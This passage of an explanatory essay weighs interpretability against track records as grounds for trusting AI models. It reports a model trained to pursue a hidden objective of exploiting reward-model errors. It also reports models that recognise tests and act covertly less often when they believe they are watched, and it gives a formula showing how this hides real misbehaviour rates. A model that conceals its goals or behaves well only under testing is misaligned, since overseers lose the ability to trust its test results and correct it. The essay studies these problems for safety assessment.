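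This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly right, but a weaker reason to think it is the only right one. Two explanations could make the same successful predictions, as the two accounts of the tiny network do. Researchers may not always need to choose between them. An engineer can use either account if both predict the same result from a repair. The choice matters when one would lead a reviewer to approve the model and the other to reject it.

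### Explanations of a stand-in

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model. They then describe the second network's features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether such descriptions still hold when the wording changes.

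In one example, the stand-in's strongest features for a request about "culture" concern growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would block the first request and allow the second, although both mean the same thing.

To measure this effect, the researchers compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording. They used the Jaccard index:

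J = features on both lists / features on either list

If the lists share 10 of their 20 features, J is 10/30, or 0.33. The researchers tested nine combinations of stand-ins and small open models. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average J ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. A value of 0.13 means the lists share fewer than 5 of their 20 features. The researchers couldn't try every rewording, so the worst case may be lower.

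The stand-in causes only part of this instability. The language model's own next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the single-word substitutions, and a faithful description of the model should change when its predictions do. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to calculate how far the stand-in's output could be from the activity it was meant to reproduce. This gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2, a small, older language model, and larger in the later layers. They doubt that features from the later layers support meaningful interpretations.

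They also narrowed the gap by retraining one stand-in with the verifier's results in mind, which cut the largest difference that the verifier couldn't rule out by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive rewording. They attribute this mainly to the model rather than the stand-in, because the retrained stand-in was much closer to the model. An auditor would still have trouble using those features to decide which requests to block, but she would better understand why.

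### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The best evidence that looking inside a model can reveal an unspecified fault comes from an exercise at Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not readily reveal. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers taught a chatbot about a list of supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others on the list, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, whatever the user wanted.

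Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three discovered its hidden objective, using methods that included studying the model's features, searching its training data and trying to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not discover the objective.

This result supports the argument for mechanisms better than the saliency map experiments did, because nobody had told the teams what fault to look for. But the three successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how they would have done with the model's internal activity alone. They were specialists who knew they were taking part in an audit, and somebody had planted the fault. Four teams are also too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

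Developers have also reported internal evidence in their system cards. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reports that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to ordinary use. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Ordinary test scores could not have shown that part of the good behaviour depended on this recognition. The experiment is less informative about the model's behaviour in real use, because suppressing a pattern may have other effects, and the researchers could suppress only the patterns they had found.

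### The dispute over interpretability as assurance

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. Two criticisms of such hopes appeared the following month.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of research have produced little practical insight into how AI systems behave. They think this is because a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and people can't reduce such a system to an account of its parts short enough to understand. They recommend working from the top down by studying large patterns of activity that accompany behaviour such as lying, without first explaining every neuron.

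Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current methods miss too much to establish that a model is not deceiving people. A researcher who finds no sign of deception may have looked in the wrong place, or the sign may be in model activity that the tools fail to reconstruct. Nanda wants developers to use both interpretability and behavioural tests, in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. Behavioural tests alone are not enough, since a capable model could behave well only when it is being tested.

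Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a partial answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott. They admit that the field depends on an unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms successful networks learn. But they argue that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing a model's behaviour requires a very precise explanation, though a rough one may be enough for monitoring it. The teams that found the hidden objective did so without anything close to a complete account of the model.

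The complexity objection is therefore strongest against complete explanations, and the results from small networks suggest that it is a serious one. Gross and colleagues understood a single-layer network almost perfectly, but their shortest proofs still guaranteed much less accuracy than the network had, because of noise they couldn't explain. A language model has many more layers and far more kinds of feature. Top-down methods don't need a complete explanation, but Nanda's objection still applies to them. A pattern that accompanies lying in a researcher's examples may be absent when the model deceives someone in a way those examples don't cover.

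Nanda's objection is harder to answer. One well-supported mechanism is enough to show that a model penalises a group of applicants, but to show that no such mechanism exists, a researcher would have to account for everything that could affect their scores. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that tests of behaviour miss. They also list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using these methods for safety.

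Many AI products combine a language model with search tools, stored notes and other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that explaining the language model may then do little to explain how the whole system behaves, just as studying one trader may not explain a market. Better tools for looking inside the model wouldn't remove this limit. An auditor could understand how a model writes each message and still not foresee what a group of such models will do together.

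A developer who uses internal evidence to argue that a model is safe can make the claim easier to check by reporting what the methods missed. "We found no features linked to deception" could mean that the researchers examined nearly all of the model's activity or only a small part of it. It would help readers to know how much activity the tools failed to reconstruct and how often they found deception that someone had planted on purpose. Dykstra includes such a record of unknowns among his conditions for relying on a system that nobody fully understands. He also wants a named person to be responsible for the record and keep it up to date, because an explanation of last month's model may not fit the one in use today.

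## Trust based on reliability instead of explanation

People can trust a device because it keeps giving the right result, without a proof or an explanation of how it works. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives two examples. Heart patients who get a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop as they come to trust the device, and doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt well-studied systems from the need for explanation, but some philosophers go further and hold that evidence of reliability can justify trust in any computer system, even one that nobody can explain.

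### Process reliabilism

One traditional view is that a belief is justified if the believer can give good reasons for it. In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* treats this as the original statement of process reliabilism. On Goldman's view, a woman with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table even if she doesn't know how vision works.

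Goldman later compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and you still have the machine tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. If a bad machine made today's cup by luck, the chance is lower:

P(next cup is good | reliable machine) > P(next cup is good | lucky machine)

Goldman's theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. The woman looking at the cup doesn't need to know this, but a hospital choosing between two diagnostic models needs a way to find out which one is reliable.

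### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek (*Grounds for trust*, 2018) adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A simulation may perform far more steps than any person could check, so if people had to check every step, they would never be justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek hold that researchers are justified if the simulation is reliable, but they also expect researchers to have reasons for calling it reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons.

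Verification and validation come first. In simulation work, verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with real-world measurements. Durán and Formanek consider both relatively strong because they rest on mathematics.

Robustness analysis tests whether models built on different assumptions give the same result. A team led by Marco Ajelli compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas connected by travel. Both predicted nearly the same peak time, but the second predicted 5 to 10 per cent more infections because it assumed that everyone in an area mixed evenly. The predicted timing was therefore more trustworthy than the predicted size. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share a flaw. For example, the pneumonia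 project's rule learner and logistic regression agreed about asthma because they were trained on the same hospital records.

Another source is a history of successes and failures, since programmers tend to keep techniques that work and drop those that don't. The last source is expert knowledge. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. Durán and Formanek usually consider this a weak source because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic, but they give it more weight in climate science, where researchers have too little data for thorough validation.

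Each source needs its own support. For instance, a simulation that starts from a random arrangement is only as trustworthy as its random number generator. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends. Explanation has the same problem, since someone who trusts a model because of a saliency map needs a reason to trust the map.

### Indicators for machine learning

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and replaces the four sources with three types of reliability indicator. Each type has many instances, called "tokens", such as one validation test of one model.

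| Type of indicator | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How well people built, tested and maintain the algorithm | Error rates on new data |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Whether the algorithm uses sound concepts and knowledge | A drug-search system that includes known links between genes and diseases |
| Social construction of reliability | Whether the relevant communities accept the outputs after testing and debate | Doctors dispute which patients should take the drug |

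Researchers used the drug-search system BenevolentAI to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The team that proposed it largely accepted this, and the debate helped establish which patients the recommendation was sound for.

As an example of bad technical indicators, Durán cites Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup to stop a software fault from hurting someone.

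Durán insists that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish convicted or wanted people from everyone else. They reported an AUC of 0.954. An AUC is not a share of correct answers, although Durán describes this result as being right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had probably found some real pattern in the photographs.

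Durán argues that nobody would be justified in calling a person a criminal based on the network's output. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any research on either. This conclusion is sensible, but it extends the usual meaning of "reliable". If the network really were right about most people, Goldman's simple definition would seem to make it reliable. Durán can reject the network only because the other indicators require more than a tendency to be right. He also doubts that its accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs, an objection Goldman could share.

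### Assessing a person and a model together

A model rarely decides alone, so Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the theory to a person and a model working together. The pair achieves complementarity if its error is lower than either would have alone:

L_pair < min(L_person, L_model)

In the earlier example, Ben's first answers were right in 68 of 100 cases and the AI was right in 80. Together they were right in 85, so they achieved complementarity. But Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which, on average, people working with AI did not beat the better of the two working alone.

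Complementarity is also only a relative measure, so a team can achieve it and still be wrong most of the time. For example, a person who is right 30 per cent of the time and a model that is right 40 per cent of the time achieve it if they are right 45 per cent of the time together. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat it as one indicator among many, and they want separate results for relevant subgroups.

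### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that when people's knowledge of causes is incomplete, checking that something works can matter more than explaining why it does. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is still uncertain. He adds that plausible medical theories have often turned out to be wrong.

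Randomised trials in medicine set a higher standard than most machine learning meets. Researchers assign treatment by chance and then compare what happens to the two groups, whereas a held-out test only compares a model's predictions with records of what happened under the usual care. A trial that sent some pneumonia patients home on a model's advice could have exposed the asthma fault if it included enough asthmatic patients, but it would have put those patients in danger.

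Trials also depend on someone choosing what to measure. The drug rofecoxib relieved pain, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. No record of pain relief, however long, could have revealed that risk.

### Whether running a model is enough

Shen makes a stronger claim than London. He argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. He ranks people's access to a model on a ladder:

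| Level | Access | Questions a person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know the model exists | None |
| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only in limited ways | What do its inputs and outputs look like? |
| 2 | Can run it at will but can't see inside | How well does it do on any task and dataset? |
| 3 | Can run it and see inside | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen holds that people trust a model to keep a particular contract. To judge whether it will, they collect behaviour certificates, each of which pairs some evidence with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. Trustworthiness is then

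P(the model keeps the contract | the certificates)

Shen grades a certificate by how well the evidence supports its conclusion, how relevant it is to the contract and how easily people can understand it. Developers of early medical models often failed the first criterion by testing a model on patients from one hospital and concluding that it would work at another. Looking inside a model can also produce certificates. If an engineer finds that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, she can conclude that the classifier will probably miss sauce without a spoon.

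Someone with level 2 access can run the model on the contract's own tasks and data, so Shen concludes that level 2 is enough without level 3. His argument that level 2 is necessary is weaker. He points out that engineers test complex programs even after reading the code, and that regulators want drug trials as well as theories. But he concedes that for a simple model and a simple contract, knowing how the model works can be enough.

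The claim that level 2 is sufficient follows from Shen's definition of a contract as a set of tasks that a computer can score from the model's behaviour. If nobody can write the scoring rule, the model's outputs can't be scored, however many times someone runs it. Shen knows that ethical requirements are hard to express in this form, but he wants people to keep trying. He also concedes most of what Doshi-Velez and Kim need for their argument when he grants that interpretability can "gracefully handle underspecified trust contracts". His reason is that a person may see that a model is unfair and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates.

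### What counts as a right answer

Reliabilism also depends on a scoring rule. A process is reliable if it gives right answers most of the time, but an incomplete specification leaves open which answers are right. For example, the pneumonia models were very reliable when scored against recorded deaths.

Durán replies that "true" need only mean adequate for the purpose. Ferrario and colleagues similarly ask whether an output is "epistemically adequate" by the standards of its field, and one of their indicators is whether the model predicts the right thing or a poorly chosen proxy. Durán applies the theory to the pneumonia case. The asthma finding was statistically accurate, but doctors expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone. The model therefore failed on the social indicators despite doing well on the others.

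Durán's verdict is right, but it relies on hindsight. The theory requires people to scrutinise a model but includes no method for noticing a fault that doesn't show up in the accuracy figures. In the 1990s, people noticed the fault because the rule learner had produced a rule they could read.

A reliabilist could answer that testing the model's behaviour alone might have revealed the asthma fault. With level 2 access, a tester could take a patient's record, change one of the 46 findings at a time and note how the predicted risk changed. Even testing every pair of findings would involve only 46 × 45/2 = 1,035 combinations. A doctor reading the results would see that adding asthma lowered the predicted risk, and the method would work even for the neural nets that nobody could read. It might still miss faults that involve many findings at once, and some altered records would describe impossible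 patients.

This is a good answer, though it brings the two sides closer more than it refutes the case for explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would call the tester's list an explanation because it shows how much each input influenced the output. The doctor also has to judge the list using knowledge that nobody wrote into the specification. The method suits models with a short list of inputs, which a chatbot that accepts any text doesn't have.

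### Which cases the record covers

Even when people agree on what counts as correct, someone must decide which cases to include when measuring reliability. In an example from PhilPapers' *the generality problem for reliabilism*, a person believes she is looking at a computer. The process she used can be described as visual perception, visual perception under favourable conditions, or visual perception under favourable conditions at that very place and time. Each description may have a different success rate, and process reliabilists must specify which one determines whether her belief is justified.

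Suppose a hospital has tested a model on 10,000 patients, and a doctor is about to use it for an 84-year-old woman with asthma.

| Class of cases | Patients tested | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 95% |
| Patients over 80 | 1,000 | 88% |
| Patients over 80 with asthma | 50 | 60% |
| This patient alone | 1 | 0% or 100% |

Narrower classes match her more closely but provide less evidence. With 50 patients, a 95 per cent interval around the 60 per cent figure runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. The narrowest class is useless because "reliable" then means only that the answer is right this time. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem? (2013)* proves that one proposed method for choosing the class either fails to pick out a definite class or makes reliability equivalent to truth.

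Another proposal, by Jack Lyons, classifies mental processes by the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs and by the psychological variables that affect it, according to a summary on PhilArchive. This seems unlikely to help with a neural network, which typically applies the same learned weights to every patient. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) observes that an AI system is typically reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs, and argues that describing the process more finely doesn't solve this problem.

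The practical answer is to state the range of cases in which an algorithm is reliable. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. A hospital can check a model on its own patients and report results by age or illness. That is enough for many decisions, but if nobody reports the results for asthmatic patients separately, the doctor sees only the overall figure of 88 per cent.

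### The Blue Bus case

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability would be insufficient even if these problems were solved. He uses a standard example from philosophy in which a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. Blaming Blue Bus in every such case would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Yet the statistic seems a poor basis for holding the company liable, because it has no direct connection with this particular crash.

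Some models may be reliable in the same way. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that always predicts "healthy" is right 98 per cent of the time without using any information about the patient. Vandenburgh also describes a model trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, and the model had partly learned to tell the collections apart, for instance by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders.

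Vandenburgh concludes that a model is trustworthy only if its users can know that its outputs are correct, which takes more than a justified belief that happens to be true. Someone who looks at a clock that stopped at 8:14 may correctly believe that it is 8:14, but only by luck. Many philosophers therefore add a safety condition, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. The X-ray diagnosis fails this condition if a healthy patient who stood slightly differently would have received the same diagnosis.

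A reliabilist can reply that justification is often all people need. A doctor who will order a second test before treating anyone can use a model that is merely likely to be right. The reliabilist can add that a shortcut matters only if it causes mistakes, and that a wide enough test will reveal those mistakes. Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give right answers rather than a past record, so his definition covers cases that haven't happened yet. This brings his view close to Vandenburgh's, and much of the remaining dispute is about which possible cases to include.

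The safety condition doesn't always favour explanation either. Vandenburgh imagines a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

where y is also 0 or 1, and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. An explanation would show that the irrelevant feature y affects the calculation. But z is 0 whenever x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 whenever x is 1, so the model is always right. An auditor who rejected it for using y would be rejecting a perfect model.

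The Blue Bus case is most persuasive when a decision harms someone. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because 80 per cent of borrowers on her street have defaulted. The lender may be right about most people there, but she can object, as the bus company could, that the evidence isn't about her. A longer record of correct refusals wouldn't address her objection, which is to the basis of the decision and not its error rate.

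### Models that recognise tests

Inferring a system's future behaviour from its record assumes that it behaves in use as it did when people compiled the record. This assumption may not hold for language models, which can sometimes tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

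Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid such actions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the training also made the model more likely to mention in its written reasoning that it was being tested. When the researchers edited that reasoning, the model acted covertly less often if it believed it was being tested than if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests, also suggest that this recognition affects behaviour.

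By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to limit what outside testers could conclude. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Apollo found no severe misbehaviour in preliminary tests but gave no formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

The effect on a test record is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognises a share q of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests it misbehaves at the same rate r as in real use. The rate that testers measure is

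r_test = (1 − q) × r

The failure-rate calculation used for driverless cars would put r_test below about 0.1 per cent after 3,000 tests without a failure. The rate in real use could be as high as 1 per cent if q is 0.9, and 10 per cent if q is 0.99. More tests would lower these limits, but testers can calculate them only if they know q, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

In Shen's terms, the tests support a certificate about inputs that look like tests, and extending it to all inputs is a mistake. His framework also suggests a remedy, which is to replay real requests exactly as the model first received them, so that the model cannot distinguish the replay from the original. He treats a model as a fixed function, so the same input with the same random seed always gives the same output. Ferrario and colleagues would add monitoring after release, which they count among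 the indicators of reliability.

Replaying requests works best when a model gives one answer to one message. An agent that browses websites or edits files changes what it sees next, so once it does something new, testers have to simulate how the website or computer would respond. The agent may notice the simulation.
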